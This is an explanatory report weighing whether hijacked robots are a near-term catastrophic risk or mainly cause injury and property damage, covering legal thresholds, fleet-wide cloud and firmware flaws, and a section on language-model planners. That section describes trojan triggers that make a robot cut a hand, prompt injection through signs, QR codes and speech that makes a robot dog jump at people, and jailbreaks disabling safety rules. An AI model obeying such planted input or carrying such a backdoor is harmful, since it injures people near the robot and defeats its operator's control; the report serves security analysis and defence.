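# Insecure robots: near-term catastrophic risk, or mainly a cause of injury and property damage?

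## What is in dispute, and how many deaths make a catastrophe

Robot security is the part of computer security that deals with machines that move. A modern robot, car or drone carries one or more computers, which usually exchange data with something outside the machine, such as a phone, an operator's control room or the maker's cloud service. An outsider who breaks into a robot may be able to move an arm, a wheel or a rotor, as well as steal or destroy data as they could on an office computer. *Robot hazards* (2018), a review of robot accidents and security flaws, bases its case on the harm a hacked robot can do to people and property, whereas the damage from a hacked PC mostly stays virtual.

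The dispute is about the scale of harm from insecure robots. Some people think that within a few years an attacker could take over a large fleet and kill a great many people. Others expect scattered injuries, occasional deaths, wrecked property, spying and robots that stop working. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words differently, above all "catastrophe".

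### The terms

In this report, a robot is a machine that senses, computes and moves itself or its parts. This includes factory arms, robot vacuum cleaners, walking robots, drones, self-driving cars, and ordinary cars that somebody can control remotely. Other definitions are narrower. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) covers AI systems that learn through perception and action in the physical world, which excludes many industrial arms because they aren't autonomous enough. The definition matters a good deal when estimating deaths, because a debate about humanoids alone would leave out cars, which are heavier, faster and far more common.

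A robot is hijacked when an outsider's commands make it act against its owner's wishes. Even without a hijack, a robot working as its maker built it can do harm by spying. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a briefing from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, relays a finding that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without its operator's knowledge.

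Root access means full control of a robot's computer, but not necessarily of its motors, and much of the dispute is about that difference. *Robot hazards* describes a common layout with two networks: an external one through which the user operates the robot, and an internal one that links the sensors, motors and controller. The internal network often has no protection, so an intruder who reaches it may face few further obstacles to moving the robot. An independent stop, meaning a safety circuit or controller that the main computer cannot override, could still halt the machine. Recorded Future reports that a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models gave root access to anybody within radio range, though the case as described does not show an outsider moving a robot. It also reports a demonstration in which researchers took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, bypassed its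 normal controller and triggered physical movements.

Fleet compromise is the hijacking of many robots at about the same time through something they share, such as a cloud service, a cryptographic key or a software update. Recorded Future uses a similar phrase for robots that infect their neighbours by radio, and compares the result to a "physical botnet" (a botnet is a group of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker). Radio infection requires robots to be near one another, but a shared cloud service can connect robots on different continents.

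Near term means from now to about 2030. Forecasts in this field often cover longer periods, and a prediction for "the next decade" that comes true in 2035 doesn't support a claim about the next few years.

### The two views

The catastrophic-risk view holds that hijacked robots could cause mass deaths in the near term. The argument is that robots of one make run much the same software and depend on the same servers, so whoever can break into one may be able to break into all of them. The attacker can work remotely, prepare in secret, and strike when the most people are within reach. Owners have little time to react, because the harm begins when the machines move. Researchers have separately demonstrated several parts of such an attack, including gaining root access by radio and spreading an infection from robot to robot. On this view, an attacker now only has to combine them on machines that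 are heavy, fast and close to people.

Few of the people who raise this alarm hold exactly that view. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, comes close, though its worst cases assume states or similar actors equipped with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, also comes close, with an estimate of about 3,000 deaths from a mass hijack of cars.

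People who hold the injury-and-property view accept that many robots are easy to break into but doubt that mass death would follow. To cause mass death, an attacker would have to control the movement of a large number of robots at once. Each robot would have to be near a person, be capable of killing, and do so before an owner, a bystander, the maker or an independent stop intervened. If any of these conditions isn't met, the result is an injured worker or a halted production line. An attacker with that much access may also have better uses for it, such as extortion or espionage, which depend on keeping the machines running.

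Recorded Future comes closest to holding this view. Its analysts call a major cyber-physical incident with AI-driven robots almost certain in the next decade. They suggest it could be long downtime in a robot-run factory, a legal crisis after a hijacked robot injures someone, or industrial espionage. In their worked scenario, a munitions manufacturer buys 100 humanoid robots. Hostile operatives within Bluetooth range order one of them into a restricted zone, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. Despite the alarming setup, the scenario ends with weeks of lost output, fines and a cancelled government contract, and nobody gets hurt.

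*Robot hazards* sorts the consequences of insecurity into human loss and injuries, data theft and loss of privacy, and damage to a company's image. It explicitly distances itself from "any kind of Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Perlo and colleagues are harder to classify. Their physical risks include attackers using words to bypass a robot's safety rules, then using the robot to detonate explosives or run into people, but they give no death toll and list these risks alongside surveillance, job losses and discrimination.

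The injury-and-property view is better understood as an expectation that one can draw from writing like Recorded Future's than as a thesis that its authors set out to defend. Recorded Future lists likely harms but does not argue that worse ones cannot happen. It also sells security services to companies, so it naturally describes the losses that a company's board would worry about.

### Four definitions of a very bad outcome

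Whether the catastrophic-risk view is right depends partly on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Thresholds in use range from just over fifty to ten million.

The low figure comes from American state law. California's SB 53 places duties on companies that train "frontier models", which the law defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a real part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

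- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date. The threshold of 50 people is somewhat arbitrary. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft gives it as "more than 100 people", and a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50.

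New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures and the same three conditions. They are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the Act's original text. The bill was signed on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *New York S 8828* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill also says that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so if a robot maker's stock collapsed after a hack, that loss would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

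OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a much higher bar in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. A footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and explains that the company chose a high bar so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. The wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite in August. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* showed the company still applying the framework to its newest model.

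Scholars who study threats to humanity as a whole use far larger numbers. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković write that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would be a global catastrophe, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not. They leave the definition vague for disasters between those levels.

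| Definition | People | Money | Further conditions | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk", California SB 53 | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; material contribution by a frontier model that does one of three listed things | In force |
| "Catastrophic risk", New York RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same, leaving out lost share value | Same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
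| "Severe harm", OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition | In use; rewrite announced |
| "Global catastrophe", Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | Serious harm on a global scale | Scholarly usage, no legal force |

### Why one event can fall on both sides

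If somebody hijacked several lorries in one city and killed sixty people, the toll would exceed the figure in both state laws but fall far below OpenAI's "thousands". A pandemic that killed ten million people would be more than 160,000 times as deadly. A toll of 3,000 would exceed the figure in both state laws and arguably meet OpenAI's threshold, but it would still be smaller than the toll of the earthquake that Bostrom and Ćirković exclude.

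The definitions differ this much because they serve different purposes. The state laws are meant to make developers publish their safety plans and report trouble early, so a low figure suits them. Both laws also create a broader category, the "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bostrom and Ćirković wanted to pick out the dangers that matter for the whole world, so they needed a figure that few disasters in history have reached.

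The legal definition also depends on how the deaths were caused. The sixty deaths would fall outside both statutes if the lorry hijackers were people using ordinary hacking tools, because no frontier model contributed, but they would count if a frontier model ran the attack with no meaningful human oversight. Such an attack would also meet the legal definition if it hurt nobody but ruined more than a billion dollars' worth of vehicles, so a person could hold the injury-and-property view and still expect an event that California law treats as catastrophic.

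The phrase "single incident" also limits what counts as a catastrophe. *Robot hazards* cites a study that found at least 144 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries linked to robotic surgery in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The death toll is well over fifty, but the deaths occurred in separate operations over 14 years, and no attacker was involved. A fleet compromise would probably be different, with one command harming many people in many places. Neither statute's list of definitions includes "incident", so a court would have to decide whether crashes in forty cities after one malicious update are a single incident.

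The claim that hijacked robots "could be catastrophic" is of little use without an estimate of deaths. That they could kill fifty people, that they could kill a few thousand and that they could kill ten million are separate claims, and evidence for the first barely supports the last.

### A formula for the toll

A simple product helps to keep the parts of the argument separate:

D = N × f × x × d

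D is the number of people killed directly, and N is the number of machines of a given kind in service. The share of those machines that an attacker hijacks together is f, and x is the share of the hijacked machines that have people within reach. Finally, d is the average number of deaths each of these machines causes before somebody or something stops it. The formula is this reference's own way of laying out the argument and is not based on any published model or data set.

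N × f is the number of hijacked machines. Multiplying by x gives the number of those that could hurt somebody, and multiplying by d gives the number of deaths. Both f and x lie between zero and one. The value of d can be well below one, as for a vacuum cleaner, or above one, as for a lorry driven into a crowd. For a mixture of machines, the total is the sum of the products for each kind.

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold disagreement about each of f, x and d becomes a thousandfold disagreement about D. For a fleet of N robots to cause at least T deaths, f × x × d must be at least T divided by N. People who hold the catastrophic-risk view think some large fleet could meet that condition before about 2030, usually because they expect one shared flaw to make f large. People who hold the injury-and-property view may accept a large N and a worryingly large f, but expect x or d to be small.

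The factors also affect one another. A slow attack gives each machine more time to do harm, which raises d, but it also gives the maker more time to cut off the fleet, which lowers f. An attacker who waits for rush hour raises x but may lower d, since cars in a traffic jam move slowly. An estimate that multiplies the worst plausible values of all the factors can therefore describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

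D is the number of deaths if an attack happens, and the probability of an attack needs a separate estimate. An unlikely attack with a huge D may deserve less worry than a nearly certain one with a modest D. The formula also leaves out injuries, which both state laws count alongside deaths, and it covers only direct harm to people whom the machines themselves strike, crush or cut. If a hijacked drone sets fire to a fuel depot, or an attacker uses a robot to get into a hospital's computer network, the number of victims depends far more on the depot or the hospital than on the number of robots, so those deaths need a separate count.

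## How an attacker takes control of a robot

An order to a robot passes through several pieces of hardware and software before anything moves, and an attacker can break in at any of them. For example, a wheeled warehouse robot that fetches boxes with one arm receives orders through a network or radio interface, which passes them to the main computer. Planning software on that computer turns "bring the next box" into a series of actions, such as driving to a shelf and closing the gripper. A motion controller works out the speed and position of each wheel and joint, and the motors carry out the movement. In some robots, a single computer handles everything from the radio to the joints, while others have a separate motion controller that accepts only a limited set of commands.

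### From the network to the motors

An attacker can exchange messages with a robot after reaching one of its interfaces, which may be Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a mobile-phone connection, a socket on the robot's body or a link to the maker's cloud service. A login, a firewall or distance may stop the attack at this point, but some robots have required no login. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes a search of the public internet for robots running the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS is a widely used set of programs that pass messages between a robot's parts. With the owner's consent, the researchers took over one of the robots to show that a stranger could read its sensors and control its movements. They also found two of their own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which nobody had meant to put online.

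An attacker who gets from the interface into the main computer can copy camera footage, delete files, install software or lock the owner out without moving the robot. To move it, the attacker can interfere with the planning software, for instance by changing a destination or hiding an obstacle. The motion controller may still block an action that exceeds a speed or force limit, and obstacle avoidance may stop the robot in front of a person, unless the attacker can switch these checks off from the main computer.

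An attacker who breaks into the motion controller, or into the program it runs, gets closer to the motors but doesn't necessarily gain full control of them. In *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert about the programs that direct industrial robots, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, expects that an attacker with network access and "extensive knowledge of industrial robotics" could partially control a robot's movements, steal data or disable some functions. The need for such knowledge is an obstacle, but specialists have overcome it. In 2017, researchers from the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano demonstrated attacks on standard industrial robots in a controlled environment.

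After that, the attacker can move the robot only if its motors have power. When somebody triggers the emergency stop on an arm made by Universal Robots, the arm comes to a controlled halt and then loses power. Movement commands then have no effect unless the attacker can also restore the power.

### Why root access is not yet command of the motors

Depending on the robot, root access may not be enough to swing an arm at somebody. If a separate controller drives the joints, an intruder with root access to the main computer can only send requests to that controller, which may reject some of them. Without that barrier, the intruder still has to learn how the robot represents its joints and what commands it expects. A mistake may only make the robot fall over or shut down.

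In some robots, gaining root access is nearly the same as gaining control of the robot. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Хакер, reports that root access to the computer that controls the Unitree G1 humanoid's motors in effect means control of the whole robot.

An attacker may also be able to command motors without root access. The security company IOActive (2026) examined an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, and found that it accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without a login from anyone within 70 metres. Some of these commands controlled the motors. An exoskeleton in use nearly always has a person within reach, but usually only one.

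Some emergency stops and safety limits are less trustworthy than others because an attacker can override them remotely. Fortune (2017) reported that IOActive had remotely hacked the software of a Universal Robots arm and disabled key safety features. More recently, according to Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), the researcher Andreas Makris found that a remote operator could unlock a Yarbo robot lawnmower after somebody had pressed its physical emergency stop button, so the button didn't work as an independent stop.

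### The PolyScope flaw

Universal Robots makes "cobots", factory arms that work beside people without a safety cage. In May 2026 the company disclosed a serious flaw in version 5 of PolyScope, the software they run on. PolyScope's Dashboard Server, a service that accepts commands over a network, passed outside input to the operating system without filtering it properly. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), anybody who could reach the service could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found and reported the flaw, and Universal Robots fixed it in version 5.25.1.

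The attack works only if the owner has switched the service on and the attacker can reach it. Universal Robots points out that it doesn't design its arms to face the internet directly and that a company's firewall normally blocks incoming connections. But Mens noted in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks are often "flat", with little separating one machine from the next, so an attacker may not find it hard to gain a first foothold. The firewall wouldn't stop someone who had already infected another computer on the same network.

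The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, which measures how easily an attacker can get in and how badly the computer's secrecy, integrity and availability suffer, not the likely injuries. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), CISA rated the technical impact "total" and judged that the attack can be automated, which would matter in a factory with many robot arms.

Mens thinks the attacker could move the arm. She describes the control box as a general-purpose Linux computer connected to other equipment, and says the least severe outcome is complete control of a single cobot, with possible hazards to people. Universal Robots confirms that an attacker could compromise the controller. Neither its advisory nor Mens's commentary mentions a test in which an outsider made an arm move near somebody, so the physical danger here is a well-informed inference rather than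 a demonstrated result.

Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) says that "safety alone is no longer enough". This is a fair point, particularly about cobots. A fence protects people from a conventional industrial robot whatever happens to its software, but people working beside a cobot depend on its built-in force limits, safety controller and emergency stop. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists ISO 13849, a standard for the design of safety-related control systems, among those that apply to its field. The standard deals mainly with faults, and a system that copes well with a broken sensor won't necessarily cope with an intruder. IOActive's 2017 result gives some reason to doubt that a cobot's safety system would, though it concerned much older software.

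Sources disagree on whether anybody has used the PolyScope flaw in a real attack. CISA recorded no exploitation as of 8 May, and Universal Robots knew of no reports to the agency when it published its advisory on 11 May. The Russian security company Positive Technologies describes exploitation as confirmed in *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), an entry last updated on 31 May. Both accounts could be right if an attack took place later in May. Until somebody identifies a victim or describes an incident, it would be unwise to treat the entry as evidence of a real-world attack on robots.

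### The Vision 60 flaws

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, disclosed three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls it. Unlike the PolyScope flaw, these give an attacker the operator's controls, so the attacker has little need for root access.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws. The most direct is a missing login, which lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and send commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets someone with a modified version of the app join a session the real operator has already started, intercept video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing.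 The third is unprotected communications, which let an attacker on the local network get between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

This last ability matters most for physical harm. An operator who sees a robot misbehave will normally reach for the remote control, but the attacker can block its use, so somebody would have to stop the robot another way. Otherwise the attacker seems to get roughly the same control as a legitimate user. Any limits the robot's software places on an operator's commands presumably apply to the attacker too, and INCIBE does not describe a way around them.

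All three flaws require the attacker to be on the robot's network or close to it, so a distant attacker would first have to break into something nearby. Not every flaw in the Vision 60 has this requirement. In October 2025, INCIBE had already reported a different set, for version 0.27.2 of the robot, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). The worst allowed an attacker to impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control, and the robot accepts such connections over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. Another involved Wi-Fi and login credentials that researchers had recovered from the app. The two sets concern different products and versions, and INCIBE doesn't claim that they can be combined into one long-distance attack.

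Both times, INCIBE wrote that nobody had reported a solution. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws without telling the agency, but an owner who relied on the advisories would find no update to install.

### Attacks through the model that plans the robot's actions

Some newer robots use a language model to plan their actions. The model receives a request in ordinary language, often with camera images, and produces a list of actions for the robot's other software to carry out. An attacker who can influence that list may not need to break into the robot's computer.

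One method is to tamper with the model before its owner installs it. A "trojan" is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that a particular trigger later sets off. *MuTRAP* (2025), from Binghamton University, applies the idea to robots, with unusual words as triggers. The researchers tested a tampered planner on a Universal Robots arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled base. When they asked the planner to serve an apple and added a trigger word to the request, it produced a plan in which the robot placed the apple on a cutting board, picked up a knife and cut a hand.

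The experiment shows, as intended, that real hardware can carry out a harmful plan. Each step was an action the robot could perform, so the software below the planner had no obvious reason to reject it. But the attack works only if someone has access to the model beforehand, the trigger word turns up in a request, and both a knife and a hand are within reach. The researchers write of "catastrophic consequences", but the harm in their example is one injured hand, far below even the lowest threshold in the state laws.

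*MuTRAP* leaves a formal study of defences to later work. One obvious defence is a separate program that checks each finished plan before the robot starts. It could catch an instruction to cut a hand, regardless of which word triggered the instruction. A plan to leave a heavy box where it might fall on somebody would be much harder to detect.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts words where the robot will see or hear them, and the model treats them as instructions. This requires no tampering in advance. It works because the model processes the operator's request together with input from the robot's surroundings and cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from other words. In a study led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, misleading text on signs, posters or other objects could hijack the decisions of autonomous systems (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). The university calls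 the study the first academic exploration of the threat.

At the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, a security team called BT6 presented experiments with a Unitree Go2 robot dog and two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, the team used only the ordinary camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or changing the robot's firmware. In one experiment, the team compared the dog's behaviour before, during and after somebody spoke certain phrases nearby, and found that speech could make it behave more aggressively. In another, the dog's behaviour changed noticeably after the camera read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump at them.

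BT6 distinguishes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in ways that contradict its task or safety rules. It may follow the attacker's commands instead of the operator's. Or something it took in earlier may make it ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders, possibly including an order to stop. The team also examined the dog's firmware and found a built-in skill for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. BT6 also reports that certain combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. If so, the planner can turn off some of the checks that should catch a bad plan. Antipov doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate, so his report shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

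iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by VicOne, a car and robot security company, at a 2026 conference in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to adopt a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. They then put a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists. This shows that printed text can change what a robot does, but the flyer only switched the dog from one trained gesture to another.

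Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports 100 percent success for an automated method of getting these robots to ignore their safety rules, including getting a self-driving system to collide with pedestrians. Attackers can also use prompts to carry out a conventional hack. The abstract of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk from the German hackers' association CCC, describes how a single sentence to the language agent on a Unitree humanoid led to root access.

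An attacker can also stop a robot with words. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) injected very short phrases that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel. The model treated them as genuine alerts and halted or disrupted its task. The paper tested four models and seven defences that relied only on instructions to the model, and found that such defences suppress the attack only with a trade-off. A model that readily obeys warnings is safer around people but easier for a prankster or an extortionist to stop. In most settings, the result would be lost service rather than injury.

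### A database of robot flaws

The cases so far are individual machines that somebody chose to examine. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) relays its first results, which cover data up to 16 November:

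| Records that concern robots specifically | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 255 | 100% |
| Usable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%. The contrast suggests, as the Vision 60 did, that robot makers are slow to fix flaws, or at least to report fixing them. Only eight of the 1,134 records the group assessed described flaws that required physical access to the hardware.

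The group stresses that the 81 reflect its own analysis, not proven attacks. According to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the researchers behind VicOne's Lab R7 organise the group's hacking village, and VicOne sells risk assessments and monitoring for robots. The company therefore benefits when robots look dangerous, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

A larger problem is that the database counts each flaw once, regardless of how many machines have it. A flaw in a laboratory prototype adds one record, as does a flaw in a product that half a million households own. The totals also depend on which robots researchers can afford to buy and choose to investigate, so a maker with no records may not have been studied. A confirmed fix means that an update exists, but owners may not have installed it. A flaw with no confirmed fix may have been fixed in an unannounced update.

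The flaws that are easy to reach may not be the ones that could hurt people. The two counts, 167 and 81, add up to less than the total of 255, so there may be no overlap, and the table alone doesn't show that dozens of dangerous robots are open to anyone on a network. Some overlap is very likely, though, and the Vision 60 shows how little an attacker may need beyond a network connection to make a robot move. The size of that overlap would be a better measure of the danger than any of the published totals, especially alongside the number of robots that each flaw affects.

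## How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

Breaking into ten thousand robots one at a time would be slow, and the owners of the first few would probably raise the alarm. An attacker could instead hijack many at once by abusing a cloud service or credential that all the machines share, sending them a malicious over-the-air update, or infecting one robot and letting the infection spread to its neighbours. Each method raises f, the share of machines hijacked together in the toll formula. The evidence is strongest for cloud services and weakest for updates.

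### A shared cloud service or credential

Many consumer robots keep a connection open to their maker's servers. When an owner presses a button in the phone app, the app sends a command to a server, which passes it to the robot. The server should check who sent the command and whether that person may control that robot. Several makers left out the ownership check, so credentials from one machine or account worked on everybody else's machines too.

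In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a token meant to prove that he owned it. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to their cameras, microphones and floor plans. He wasn't trying to attack anyone, which suggests that finding a flaw this large doesn't always take much money or planning.

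The Yarbo case involved heavier machines. The company's garden robot weighs about 200 pounds, runs on tank treads, and can carry mowing blades or a snowblower. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports that in May 2026 Andreas Makris, whose finding about the robot's emergency stop was discussed earlier, showed a journalist a live map on which he was tracking more than 11,000 of the machines worldwide. From Germany, Makris steered one that was mowing a field in upstate New York, and later took over another in California while Hollister stood beside it. Hollister also visited two owners, who confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had obtained were theirs.

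Makris therefore demonstrated control of two machines and inferred control of the other 11,000. The inference is strong because every Yarbo had the same root password, and each firmware update restored it if an owner had changed it. Every robot also had a remote-access tunnel that Yarbo had installed and owners could not disable. In its reply, Yarbo (2026) called the core technical findings accurate.

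A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, reported related flaws. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the phone app contained the same credentials for all users and devices. Anyone who extracted them could send commands to any robot using its serial number, which the service included in the data it broadcast. Removing the shared credentials from the app would not have been enough because, as NVD's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) notes, the cloud did not check which robots a user was entitled to control. Even one customer's legitimate login could therefore have given access to the whole fleet.

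The largest fleet in these cases belongs to Shark, a brand of vacuum cleaners. Each connected Shark vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that relays its messages. A researcher known as tokay0 found that an attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he watched a single AWS region for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816, or 44 percent, replied to a probe.

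The replies from 673,816 vacuums show that an outsider could message robots on that scale and get answers, which is more than anyone showed in the Yarbo case. They don't show that the vacuums were hijacked. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* describes the test as a way to find out which machines supported remote commands. Tokay0 tested actual control only on vacuums he had bought, and Modern Robotics puts their number at two. It is still an inference that a harmful command would have worked on most of the vacuums that replied.

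*Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports that researchers found 14 flaws in the online services of another maker, Mammotion, which produces robot mowers. Some exposed personal data and some allowed remote control of a machine. An attacker could have retrieved data from about 337,000 accounts, but that doesn't mean the attacker could have driven 337,000 mowers.

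Humanoids have had similar flaws. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. According to the abstract, the flaw let the team take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. This describes what the flaw allowed, not how many robots the team controlled.

A command sent through the cloud can arrive within seconds, regardless of distance. The attack's reach depends mainly on how many machines are online and whether the attacker can find their serial numbers or other addresses. It may also depend on how the maker has divided its service. Shark certificates worked only within their own AWS region, so an attacker would have needed one from each region to reach the whole fleet.

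The maker can respond through the same servers by canceling a credential, correcting the permissions or shutting down the service, and owners don't have to install anything. SharkNinja, the company behind Shark, repaired its flaw this way. The day after Makris went public, Yarbo said it had already disabled the remote-access tunnels and reset the root passwords. CISA said in an advisory the following month that it knew of no public exploitation of the flaws it described.

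A central repair can be fast, but a company may take a long time to decide to make one. Tokay0 says he first told SharkNinja about the flaw on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged his report on 12 March and promised in early July to finish the repair by the 10th. It missed that date, and he published his findings. According to Modern Robotics, he records the flaw as patched on 20 July, more than four and a half months after his first report. This delay is a better guide to how long a quiet attacker might have to prepare than to how long a visible attack would last, because a company would surely act faster if its machines were openly attacking people.

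Shutting down the cloud service stops new commands but doesn't necessarily remove software that an attacker has already installed. An attacker with root access might therefore prepare in advance by installing a program on each machine that runs at a set time without needing the connection. This isn't far-fetched, since Hollister reports that hackers could remotely reprogram a Yarbo. But the program would have to work on thousands of machines without anybody noticing it, and neither Makris nor tokay0 tried this across a fleet.

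### A malicious over-the-air update

An update replaces some or all of a robot's software, so a malicious update could give an attacker deeper control than a stolen login. It could change how the robot plans its movements, remove speed limits that exist only in software, and block later repairs. An independent stop should still work if the update cannot reach its controller.

The usual defence is a digital signature. The maker signs each update with a private key, which it keeps secret. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. If somebody alters the update on the way, the signature no longer matches and the robot should reject the file. An attacker who takes over the download server still needs the private key, a way to insert malicious code before the maker signs the update, or a robot that doesn't check signatures properly.

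Unitree robots appear to have had a weakness of this last kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but attackers could get the key material protecting the encryption. An unauthorised person could then alter an update, and the robot might accept the altered version. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026, including the Go2 robot dog, so differences between models offered little protection.

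According to the entry, however, there was no publicly documented way to subvert the update process and insert poisoned firmware. So far, there is evidence that the robots could accept a malicious update, but not that an attacker could get Unitree's system to deliver one to every customer. An attacker might combine the firmware flaw with a separate flaw in Unitree's cloud service, but that is conjecture.

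Yarbo's repairs give some idea of how fast an update spreads. In a follow-up notice, Yarbo (2026) said that updates installed automatically once a machine was online and took about 30 minutes. But the company was sending out the new firmware in waves. Hollister reported in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (2026) that it had reached the first 1,000 machines by 11 May, four days after Makris published his findings. If Makris's count is right, those machines made up less than a tenth of the fleet.

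Sending updates in waves also limits the damage from a bad one, because the maker can halt the release when the first machines misbehave. An attacker who controlled the release system could update every machine at once. One who had only slipped code into an ordinary update would have to wait for the normal schedule, and would probably keep the code inactive until most machines had installed it.

A malicious update may also be harder to fix than a stolen login. If the altered software blocks further updates, the maker can't repair the robot remotely, and someone may have to reinstall the software by hand. Owners could still switch the robots off or let their batteries run down, which would end the immediate danger even if the robots stayed unusable for weeks.

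### From one robot to the next

A wormable flaw doesn't require a shared server at the moment of attack. The infected robot looks for others nearby, breaks into them in the same way, and they repeat the process. Whether this grows into an outbreak depends on a number that also describes the spread of disease:

R = k × p

Here k is the average number of vulnerable, uninfected robots that an infected robot meets before somebody cleans it or switches it off, and p is the chance that it infects each of them. The infection dies out if R is below one and grows if R is above one, at least until few robots are left to infect.

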